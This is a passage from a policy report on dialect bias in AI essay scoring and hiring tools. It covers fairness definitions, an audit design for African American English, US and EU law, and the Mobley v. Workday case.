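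The conditional measure can also mislead when human scores are imprecise. Suppose a German speaker and a Japanese speaker both get a 3. In this sample, German speakers were mostly strong and Japanese speakers mostly weaker, so the German speaker's 3 is more likely to be too low for her answer than the Japanese speaker's. A perfectly accurate system would tend to score her higher, and the measure would count that as bias. Two human raters' scores for the same answers correlated at only 0.66, so this could explain part of the difference.

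A similar problem affects Gayed's (2026) *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, which used a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 to score 12,100 TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 languages. ETS had rated 61 percent of the German speakers' essays "high", but only 17 percent of the Japanese speakers'. Gayed therefore compared essays only within the same ETS band (low, medium or high), and in every band the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages. This may be bias, but the bands are broad. The medium band runs from 2.5 to 3.5, and a group with many high essays probably also has more essays near the top of the medium band. The exact ETS scores would help settle this, but they aren't public.

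### Definitions of a fair decision

American testing standards, which Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 3 Test Fairness* quotes, state that fairness has "no single technical meaning". When a score leads to a decision, such as whether to accept an applicant, these definitions are common:

- Equal selection rates: the system accepts the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates: it accepts the same share of the qualified people in each group, and the same share of the unqualified people (the false-positive rate).
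- Equal precision: the same share of the people it accepts from each group are qualified.
- Counterfactual fairness: the decision about a person would be the same if they had belonged to another group. For text, this report uses the term more narrowly, to mean that the judgement stays the same when only the variety changes.

Selection rates, error rates and precision usually can't all be equal across groups at once. The table shows a system that accepts 80 percent of the qualified people in each of two groups and has a precision of 80 percent in both.

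| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and accepted | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 100 | 60 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 8.6% |

An unqualified person in Group A is more than twice as likely to be accepted as one in Group B. To raise Group B's false-positive rate to 20 percent, the system would have to accept 140 of its 700 unqualified applicants, and precision for that group would fall to 63 percent. To equalise selection rates at 50 percent, it would have to accept 500 people from Group B, of whom at most 300 could be qualified.

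The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, *s* the share of its qualified members that the system accepts, and *v* the precision, then:

false-positive rate = s × [ p / (1 − p) ] × [ (1 − v) / v ]

If *p* differs between two groups but *s* and *v* are the same, the groups' false-positive rates must differ, unless the system accepts no unqualified people or no qualified people.

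The most important definition of fairness depends on how mistakes affect people. In hiring, a qualified person who is rejected usually has the strongest complaint, so the system should accept qualified people at the same rate in every group. For AI detectors, equal false-positive rates matter most, because each false positive is an accusation against an honest student.

Counterfactual fairness doesn't conflict with the other definitions in this way, and evaluators can test it without knowing which writers are qualified. But a system that gave every text the same score would pass. The test shows only that the language variety of a text doesn't affect its score, so evaluators also need evidence that the score measures what it is meant to measure.

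#### When the labels are biased

These calculations assume that someone knows who is qualified. In practice, "qualified" often means that a human grader or recruiter thought so. Suppose the people in Group B write in AAE and 500 of them are in fact qualified, but graders wrongly failed 200 of those 500 for the grammar in their writing. A system that copies the graders exactly makes no errors according to their labels, so it passes the tests for equal error rates and equal precision even though it rejects 40 percent of Group B's qualified applicants.

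A system that accepted all 500 would look much worse. According to the labels, 200 of them are unqualified, so Group B would have a false-positive rate of 29 percent and a precision of 60 percent. An auditor who trusted the labels would reject the fair system and approve the biased one.

Biased labels are especially hard to detect in judgements of writing because no later event reveals an essay's true mark, whereas a bank eventually finds out who repaid a loan. Human markers also can't assess an essay's argument without seeing the dialect it is written in. Madnani and colleagues note that raters' own linguistic background can affect how they score other people's language. The three essay measures are calculated as if human scores were correct, which Loukina and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

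An auditor can compare selection rates without labels, and would find that the copying system accepts 500 people from one group and 300 from the other. This comparison wouldn't show whether biased grading or a real difference in preparation caused the gap. To find out, the auditor could give graders the same texts in both varieties, with each grader seeing only one version of each text.

### Three policies towards language variety

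An evaluator who wants to treat writers of African American English fairly could convert every text to Standard American English, require equal scores across varieties, or judge each text by the norms of its own variety.

#### Converting every text to SAE

If software rewrites every text in SAE before scoring, the score can't depend on phrases like *don't never*, and nobody has to ask about writers' backgrounds. But the conversion can change the meaning. An inaccurate tool might turn "my supervisor be asking me to train the new people" into "my supervisor is asking me to train the new people", which makes a regular responsibility sound like a single request. Conversion also erases the writer's voice, which may be part of what a personal essay is meant to measure. People who already write in SAE face little risk from conversion mistakes.

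Converting the text wouldn't reliably hide who wrote it either. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that language models can't achieve "fairness through unawareness", or keeping a sensitive trait out of a model's input. Too many features of a text hint at its writer, even how often they use *I*. Removing these hints can also remove meaning. In one of their examples, Alice has an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Replacing "in Portugal" with "in a country" removes the hint that she went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese.

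Conversion makes most sense for narrow tasks, such as finding how many years of experience an applicant reports, as long as someone can check the original.

#### Requiring equal scores

An automated evaluation of argument or work experience should give a text the same score in African American English (AAE) as in Standard American English (SAE). Anyone with suitable pairs of texts can test whether it does. This requirement would make no sense for an exam on SAE, because equal scores would ignore the skill being tested. Developers also need a method for meeting the requirement. When Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give equal scores, some gaps shrank and others grew.

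Requiring equal average scores for AAE and SAE writers is a much cruder rule. If one group went to worse schools, its essays may contain weaker arguments, and equal averages would hide what the schools failed to teach. A developer could also meet the rule by adding points to every essay from one group, without improving the scoring.

#### Judging each variety by its own norms

A scorer could accept habitual *be* as correct AAE and mark down only departures from AAE's rules, such as *my sister be at work right now*. This recognises a skill that SAE-only marking penalises, and distinguishes dialect from carelessness. But the scorer has to work out which variety the writer is using, which could amount to guessing their race. It may also force one label onto someone who mixes varieties, and many second-language users don't write in a variety with settled norms. The marks are also hard to compare,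 since nobody knows whether a 4 for grammar in AAE reflects as much skill as a 4 in SAE. A high mark for AAE would also give little help to a student who wants to learn SAE.

For most uses, the best approach is to require equal scores for paired texts that have the same content in AAE and SAE, and to choose a scorer that can interpret AAE accurately. If command of SAE matters for the decision, it should be marked separately so that weak SAE can't lower the mark for argument.

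#### When group differences should count

Treating everyone identically can be unfair. *A “Conditional” Sense of Fairness in Assessment* (Mislevy, Haertel and colleagues, 2013) points out that standard conditions usually remove irrelevant advantages, but that identical tests can be less fair when students are more diverse. For a student with poor eyesight, for example, a printed maths exam also tests vision. According to ETS, more testing specialists now want tests to actively promote equity, although it isn't clear how to do this in practice.

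An evaluator has to consider a writer's language variety to understand what a text means. Checking whether a system works for different groups also requires information about which groups writers belong to. A company that refuses to collect it can't discover that its software works poorly for writers of African American English. But the company shouldn't use that information to give two people different scores for the same demonstrated skill, as separate models for each first language could.

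### Can anyone certify a general-purpose model as fair?

Anthis and colleagues argue that a developer cannot certify a general-purpose model as fair once and for all, even with better data and tests. If they are right, schools and employers have to test the model themselves.

Equal error rates and similar fairness criteria only make sense for a particular population and outcome. A hiring tool for one city has both, but a chatbot's developer doesn't know everyone who will use it or what for. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work showing that no nontrivial model can be fair across every population it might be used on.

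The information an evaluation should use depends on its purpose. A lender should ignore a customer's gender, but a doctor may need to know it. Likewise, a model should ignore dialect when it marks an argument, but it needs that information when a user asks which dialect a text is in. Removing information about dialect from the model to make its marking fair would make it worse at identifying dialects.

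Systems that are fair on their own may also be unfair when used together. Suppose two screening tools each accept half the applicants from Group A and half from Group B, and an employer interviews only people who pass both. If the tools accept the same people in Group A but their choices overlap only by chance in Group B, the employer will interview 50 percent of Group A and 25 percent of Group B.

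Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved their argument mathematically, and that new definitions of fairness might avoid the problems. They also leave open how far a model could satisfy the existing definitions in practice, which an employer choosing between two imperfect models needs to know.

A developer could also seek a narrower certificate, showing that a model marks arguments fairly in essays from American high schools and claiming nothing about hiring. A general test can still rule a model out. If a model calls AAE writers lazy in every setting that researchers try, a school can reject it without running its own study. Passing such a test would be much weaker evidence of fairness, since the model might still be unfair in a setting nobody tried.

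A system that gives the same argument a lower mark in AAE is unfair, whatever else the writer might have written, so paired texts should get equal scores. Anthis and colleagues object that a realistic counterfactual involves more than a change of writing style. This is a good reason not to treat the paired test as a complete measure of fairness, but it has less force against the requirement of equal scores.

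Anthis and colleagues also suggest that models may eventually be able to enforce fairness themselves by adapting a general instruction to each context, but warn that such a model could reinforce its own blind spots. Even a specific instruction can backfire, as with the prompts that made Llama 3.2 more biased against AAE writers.

### An audit for one use

Suppose a school district wants a model to mark the argument in history essays on a scale of 1 to 6, where any mark below 3 is a fail. Teachers will mark grammar separately.

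The auditors start by collecting real student essays, some in SAE and some with many features of AAE. People who write both varieties then rewrite each essay in the other variety, so the rewritten version isn't always the AAE one. Other AAE speakers, who don't know which version is the original, check that both make the same argument in the same tone and sound like something a student would write. The auditors fix or discard pairs that fail. They also have some SAE essays reworded in SAE, to measure how much rewording alone changes the marks.

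The model marks each version separately several times, with the prompt and settings the district plans to use. If the district also wants to rank essays or mark them in batches, the auditors present the two versions side by side, in both orders, since Kondapally and colleagues generally found larger gaps in side-by-side ratings.

The auditors subtract the AAE mark from the SAE mark for each pair, average the differences, and count the essays that pass in one version and fail in the other. They then use a larger set of ordinary, unpaired essays to compare pass rates, wrongful fails and the three score measures for AAE writers, SAE writers and each large group of second-language users. RSMTool, a free program that grew out of research at ETS, can calculate the three measures.

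Several teachers, including AAE speakers, also mark the essays for argument. No teacher sees both versions of the same essay, so the difference between the two versions' average marks measures the teachers' bias. Few districts could afford as many raters per essay as the French researchers had, but even five teachers would give a more reliable mark than one.

The district should set its limits before it sees the results. Wilkens and colleagues describe guidelines for essay scoring that require automated scores to agree with human marks at a level of at least 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and no more than 0.10 below the agreement between human raters. Loukina and colleagues cite a guideline that calls for investigation when a group's average automated score differs from its average human score by more than 0.10 standard deviations. Even a difference of 0.10 can affect many students. If half would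 normally pass and marks follow a bell curve, lowering a group's marks by that much makes about 40 more of every 1,000 students in the group fail.

For marks that affect students' futures, the district could therefore refuse to use the model if any of the following is true:

- Its agreement with human marks falls short of either guideline.
- The gap between the AAE and SAE versions could plausibly exceed 0.05 standard deviations.
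- The AAE version fails while the SAE version passes in at least 1 percent more pairs than the reverse.
- Any group's average differs from its human scores by more than 0.10 standard deviations, and the auditors can't trace this to a harmless cause.
- The model's gap between the two versions is larger than the teachers'.

The words "could plausibly exceed" matter because a small audit can miss a serious gap. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation half that of the marks, 100 pairs give a margin of error of about 0.10 standard deviations of the marks. The true gap could then plausibly be twice the limit even if the audit found no gap. With 1,600 pairs, the margin falls to about 0.025.

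If the teachers prove more biased than the model, the district has a problem to fix whether or not it uses the model. If it does use the model, it should repeat the audit after every update. Gayed cites a study in which models' agreement with human scores fell between two dates. The district should also keep some pairs secret from the supplier, who could otherwise train the model to pass the test.

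## What does the law require, and who must answer for a biased judgement?

Neither US nor EU employment law lists dialect as a protected trait. An applicant rejected for writing in AAE usually has to show that the rejection amounts to race discrimination. Newer laws on automated decisions give some applicants notice, an explanation and a human review, but as of December 2026 several of these laws have not yet taken effect. Employers remain responsible for decisions they hand to software, and a US court is considering whether the companies that sell the software are responsible too.

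### Language in human rights treaties

Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both name language as a ground of discrimination. Article 14 prohibits discrimination only in people's enjoyment of the Convention's other rights, such as education and private life, which do not include a general right to a job. Article 26 requires states to prohibit discrimination in general.

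Both treaties bind states, so a rejected applicant can't simply sue a private employer under them. The United States ratified the Covenant but declared that its main provisions, including Article 26, don't by themselves create rights people can enforce in US courts. Neither article mentions dialect, but both list language and race. An AAE speaker could argue that "language" includes dialect, or rely on race instead.

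### Accent and dialect in US employment law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces it, considers it national-origin discrimination to treat people worse because they have the "linguistic characteristics" of a national origin group. An employer may still reject someone whose accent would materially interfere with the work.

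In 1989 a federal appeals court upheld the rejection of Manuel Fragante, a Filipino applicant who had the top score on the written exam for a clerk's job at Honolulu's vehicle licensing office. The court accepted the decision because his interviewers had found his accent hard to understand and the clerk had to answer the public's questions all day. It also warned that employers can use accent as a cover for prejudice, so courts should examine such decisions closely. By the same reasoning, a newspaper can require an editor to be fluent in Standard American English, but a warehouse would struggle to justify that requirement.

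Most AAE speakers were born in the United States, so race is the more natural basis for their claims. But some courts protect only traits that people can't change. In 2016 another appeals court ruled against a Black woman who had lost a job offer because she wouldn't cut her dreadlocks. It held that Title VII prohibits discrimination based on race, but not on cultural practices associated with race. An employer could argue that AAE is such a practice, especially since many of its speakers also write SAE.

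#### Disparate impact after the 2025 order

That argument is weaker against a disparate-impact claim, the legal counterpart of indirect discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma, which excluded many more Black than white workers and had no proven connection to the work. People can earn a diploma, but that didn't save the requirement. A claim under Title VII now has three steps:

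1. The applicant shows that a particular practice disproportionately excludes a protected group.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and that September the EEOC moved to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. Applicants can still sue under Title VII, which only Congress can change, but they have lost the help of an agency that could demand an employer's records.

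### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and that every employer turned him down, in one case less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that his CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs call a potential indicator of his race. A model could also infer race from an applicant's dialect, though the case isn't about dialect.

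In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Workday argued that the discrimination laws didn't cover it as a software vendor. The judge, Lin (2024), let the case continue because the laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the job of rejecting applicants to Workday. It made no difference that software did the rejecting. She imagined employers unknowingly using a tool that its vendor knew would screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. On Workday's reading of the law, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims but dismissed the claims that Workday itself had intended to discriminate.

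In June 2026 the judge ruled that Workday could be directly liable under California law for screening it carries out from its headquarters there. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she also let one plaintiff add the argument that hiring tools can detect poor health from proxies such as medical leave. She did not decide whether that argument was correct. A similar argument could treat dialect as a proxy for race. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims about age.

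The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and in September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring a class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10 Workday opposed this request and asked Judge Lin to break up the group bringing the age claim. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

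Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the case, and that plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is a reasonable objection to inferring bias from rejections alone, since employers made about one offer for every 13 applications through Workday in 2024. But similar stories from both groups don't show that their rejection rates were the same. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

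### City and state rules

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who rely heavily on automated hiring tools to have the tools independently audited every year. Employers must publish selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using a tool. The law doesn't set a minimum result that a tool must achieve in the audit, and it doesn't require the audit to examine dialect.

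Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the penalties at up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but enforcement has been weak. City officials found one apparent breach among 32 companies. The state comptroller's auditors checked the same companies for a December 2025 report and found at least 17.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new act drops most of the old one's rules on preventing discrimination and, as the National Law Review notes, concentrates on notice and recourse. It starts on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an employer whose software materially influences a hiring decision must:

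- notify applicants that it uses such software;
- within 30 days of a rejection, describe the software's role and explain how to find out its name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used;
- on request, explain how to correct inaccurate data and offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The act also covers education, housing and several other areas, but it excludes content moderation, so it doesn't protect someone whose posts a filter wrongly removes. It also excludes tools that only summarise information for a person, provided they produce no score, recommendation or other inference that influences the outcome. A summary that assesses how well an applicant suits a job, like those Nghiem and colleagues tested, would arguably still be covered.

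California's new privacy rules start on the same day but cover less. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, and only if software makes a significant decision without human involvement. Applicants can find out how the software processed their information and what output it gave. The business must also let them opt out or appeal to a person. But it needn't offer either if it uses the software only to assess ability to do a job, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. So an applicant who suspects discrimination may have to prove it before she has a right to appeal.

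California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, look more useful for dialect. They define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, which could include AAE, and they make whether an employer tested for bias relevant to a claim. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, Mills reports. These laws may not last, since the Trump administration is trying to override state AI laws, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes.

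### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk. In employment, these include filtering applications and evaluating candidates. In education, they include deciding admissions, marking students' work and detecting cheating during tests, though it is less clear that the cheating category covers an AI detector used on homework. In migration, they include helping officials examine asylum applications and judge the reliability of evidence, which seems to cover Germany's dialect software.

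Providers of high-risk systems must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers must tell candidates about the system and assign trained people to oversee it. A rejected candidate can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. But Goodwin notes that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the act. The agreed date for employment, education and migration is December 2, 2027.

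Until then, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives applicants more help. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. An employer may make such decisions in certain cases, for example with the applicant's explicit consent, but must then let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice strengthen this right. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. An employer therefore can't avoid Article 22 merely by having someone approve whatever the software recommends. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data. It suggested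 that the explanation could include how different data would have changed the result.

EU discrimination law is less help to speakers of regional dialects, because it covers racial and ethnic origin but not region. In 2010 a woman from eastern Germany sued an employer in Stuttgart that had returned her CV marked with a minus sign and "Ossi", a nickname for East Germans. She lost because the court didn't consider East Germans an ethnic group. A Bavarian writer could face the same problem if marked down by a model like those in the study by Bui and colleagues.

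### What could one rejected applicant do?

Suppose the warehouse applicant who wrote that she "don't never miss a shift" is Black. A model gives her application 2 out of 5 because it contains AAE, and the firm interviews only people who score at least 4. Nobody mentions her dialect, the firm doesn't record applicants' race, and the rejection email refers only to a strong field of applicants. The table shows what she could do without going to court.

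| Where she applies | What she could learn | What she could appeal |
|---|---|---|
| US, under federal law alone | Nothing in particular | No right to a review, though she could complain to the EEOC |
| New York City | That the firm uses a tool, and its selection rates by race and sex | No right to a review |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | The tool's role, name and developer, and the types of data it used | The decision, if a review is commercially reasonable |
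| California, from January 2027, if the firm is large enough | How the tool processed her information, and its output | The decision, unless the exception for hiring tools applies |
| EU | How the tool used her data, if the decision was solely automated | The decision, with a chance to give her view |

Colorado's right to correct data wouldn't help her, because her attendance record is accurate and the act doesn't require employers to correct scores. Draft rules from October 2026 would at least let her see her score, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, wants the state to drop this requirement because people could use scores to infer how a company's model works.

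But she couldn't tell from a 2 that dialect was the reason, and the firm may not know either. If it prompted the model for a reason, the output might be "lacks detail", a criticism that models often made of hedged answers in the study by Kharchenko and colleagues. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling suggests a better explanation. The firm could have the model score the same application in SAE several times. If the score usually rose to 4, she would know that dialect had lowered her original score.

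#### Proving it in a US court

To win a disparate-impact claim, she would first have to show that the tool disproportionately excludes Black applicants. Even a severe penalty for AAE can leave their selection rate above the four-fifths guideline. Suppose a fifth of Black applicants and no white applicants write in AAE, and the model passes 50 percent of SAE applications but only 20 percent of AAE ones:

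Black selection rate = 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%

ratio to the white selection rate = 44 / 50 = 0.88

More than a third of Black applicants would have to write in AAE before the ratio fell below 0.8. Courts also consider whether a gap could be due to chance. Chance could explain this gap with 200 Black and 800 white applicants, but would be very unlikely to with ten times as many. The applicant's best option might therefore be to sue together with people who applied to other employers through the same tool, which Workday is trying to prevent.

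She would also need data. The firm has no record of applicants' race, though lawyers could ask them or estimate it from names and addresses. Workday's filing describes a similar problem with age, which the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse because the data didn't include it. Dialect is easier to determine, since an expert can identify it from the applications.

Plaintiffs may be unable to get the most useful evidence. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a May 2026 ruling that Workday needn't hand over its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Some of Workday's customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for employers' applicant data, but the plaintiffs couldn't get it there either, because Workday had no legal right to demand it from its customers.

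Published studies such as Törnberg's could help explain how the bias arises, but they don't show what this tool did with her application. An expert would need to run the version of the tool that the firm used, with the same instructions, on her text and on an SAE rewrite of it. Colorado's act helps a little by requiring companies to keep records for three years, and those records may include the version they used.

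If she proved the disparity, the firm would have trouble defending it, because SAE has so little to do with warehouse work. She could also point to an obvious alternative, scoring attendance and experience without penalising dialect.

### Developer, vendor and employer

Three companies may have contributed to her rejection. A developer trained a general-purpose model, a vendor built it into a hiring product, and the warehouse chose the product and the cut-off. Each can plausibly blame the others. The developer never intended the model for this use, the vendor made no hiring decisions, and the employer couldn't inspect the software.

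Under US law, the employer is the first to answer for a biased hiring tool. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, quotes a lawyer who says the EEOC has made clear that employers are liable for their vendors' mistakes. *Mobley* may make the vendor liable too. The developer of the underlying model is the hardest to hold liable. Colorado's act, for instance, doesn't count a company as a developer if someone else builds the company's component into a hiring tool without its knowledge.

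Colorado's act also determines how developers and employers share the fault when an applicant sues for discrimination (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that each is liable in proportion to its fault, and the developer only if the employer used the tool as intended. The act also voids contract clauses that make one party cover the cost of another's discrimination (Holland & Knight, 2026). A vendor therefore can't use its contracts to pass the whole cost to its customers. But the act gives applicants no new right to sue. Only the state's attorney general can enforce its rules on notice and review, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first.

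Each company should be responsible mostly for what it could have known and changed. The developer is best placed to reduce a stereotype that affects every product built on its model. The vendor decides what the product scores and can test it for hiring. The employer knows what the job requires and decides how much the score counts. An employer that pastes applications into a general chatbot takes on much of the vendor's role, and it may also acquire a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act.

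The applicant shouldn't have to work out who was at fault. She dealt only with the warehouse and can't tell whether the fault lay in the model, the product or the cut-off. It would be fairer to let her claim full compensation from the employer, which could then recover part of it from the vendor. This would be hard on a small firm that bought a tool in good faith, but the firm chose the tool and can demand test results before buying.

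Vendors may keep those results secret. Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm, advise companies to have lawyers direct their testing so that it stays confidential. Without that protection, some companies might not test at all. Requiring independent audits for dialect bias, with published results, would prevent companies from avoiding the tests or withholding the results.

### What can a human review achieve?

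A reviewer who sees the score may simply follow it, as people did in the University of Washington's hiring experiment. To prevent this, Colorado's act requires a trained reviewer who considers the primary evidence, has the power to overturn the decision and "does not default to the system output". California instead exempts a business from its rules on automated decisions if it has a person who analyses the output and has the authority to change the decision. This gives businesses a reason to appoint someone who meets the definition on paper but rarely disagrees with the software.

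Colorado's draft rules would make that harder. They presume that the software influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the outcome matched it. The employer can rebut this, for example by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw objects that the presumption penalises accuracy, because a careful reviewer may agree with a correct score. He is right that agreeing with a score doesn't prove the reviewer deferred to it. But the employer knows how its staff reached a decision and the applicant doesn't, so it seems fair to ask the employer for the evidence.

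The simplest way to produce that evidence is to have reviewers read the application and record their own judgement before they see the score. This would take too long for every applicant at a large firm, but not for the few who ask for a review.

Reading first doesn't help if the reviewer shares the model's bias. A manager who thinks AAE is broken English may reject the warehouse applicant again, and the firm can say that a person checked. Written criteria such as months of experience and missed shifts would help, because the reviewer would have to find evidence for each one. A reviewer who knows AAE would also help. The firm could also slip in a few test applications in both varieties to see whether its reviewers treat them alike.

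Reviews also reach few people. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 200 AAE writers, 20 of them ask for a review, and the reviewers correct half of those decisions. Only ten of the 200 get another chance. Those who don't ask may include the people least sure of their writing or most used to rejection. When a review finds that dialect lowered a score, the employer should therefore stop using the tool for that job and reread the other applications the tool rejected, whether or not those applicants complained.
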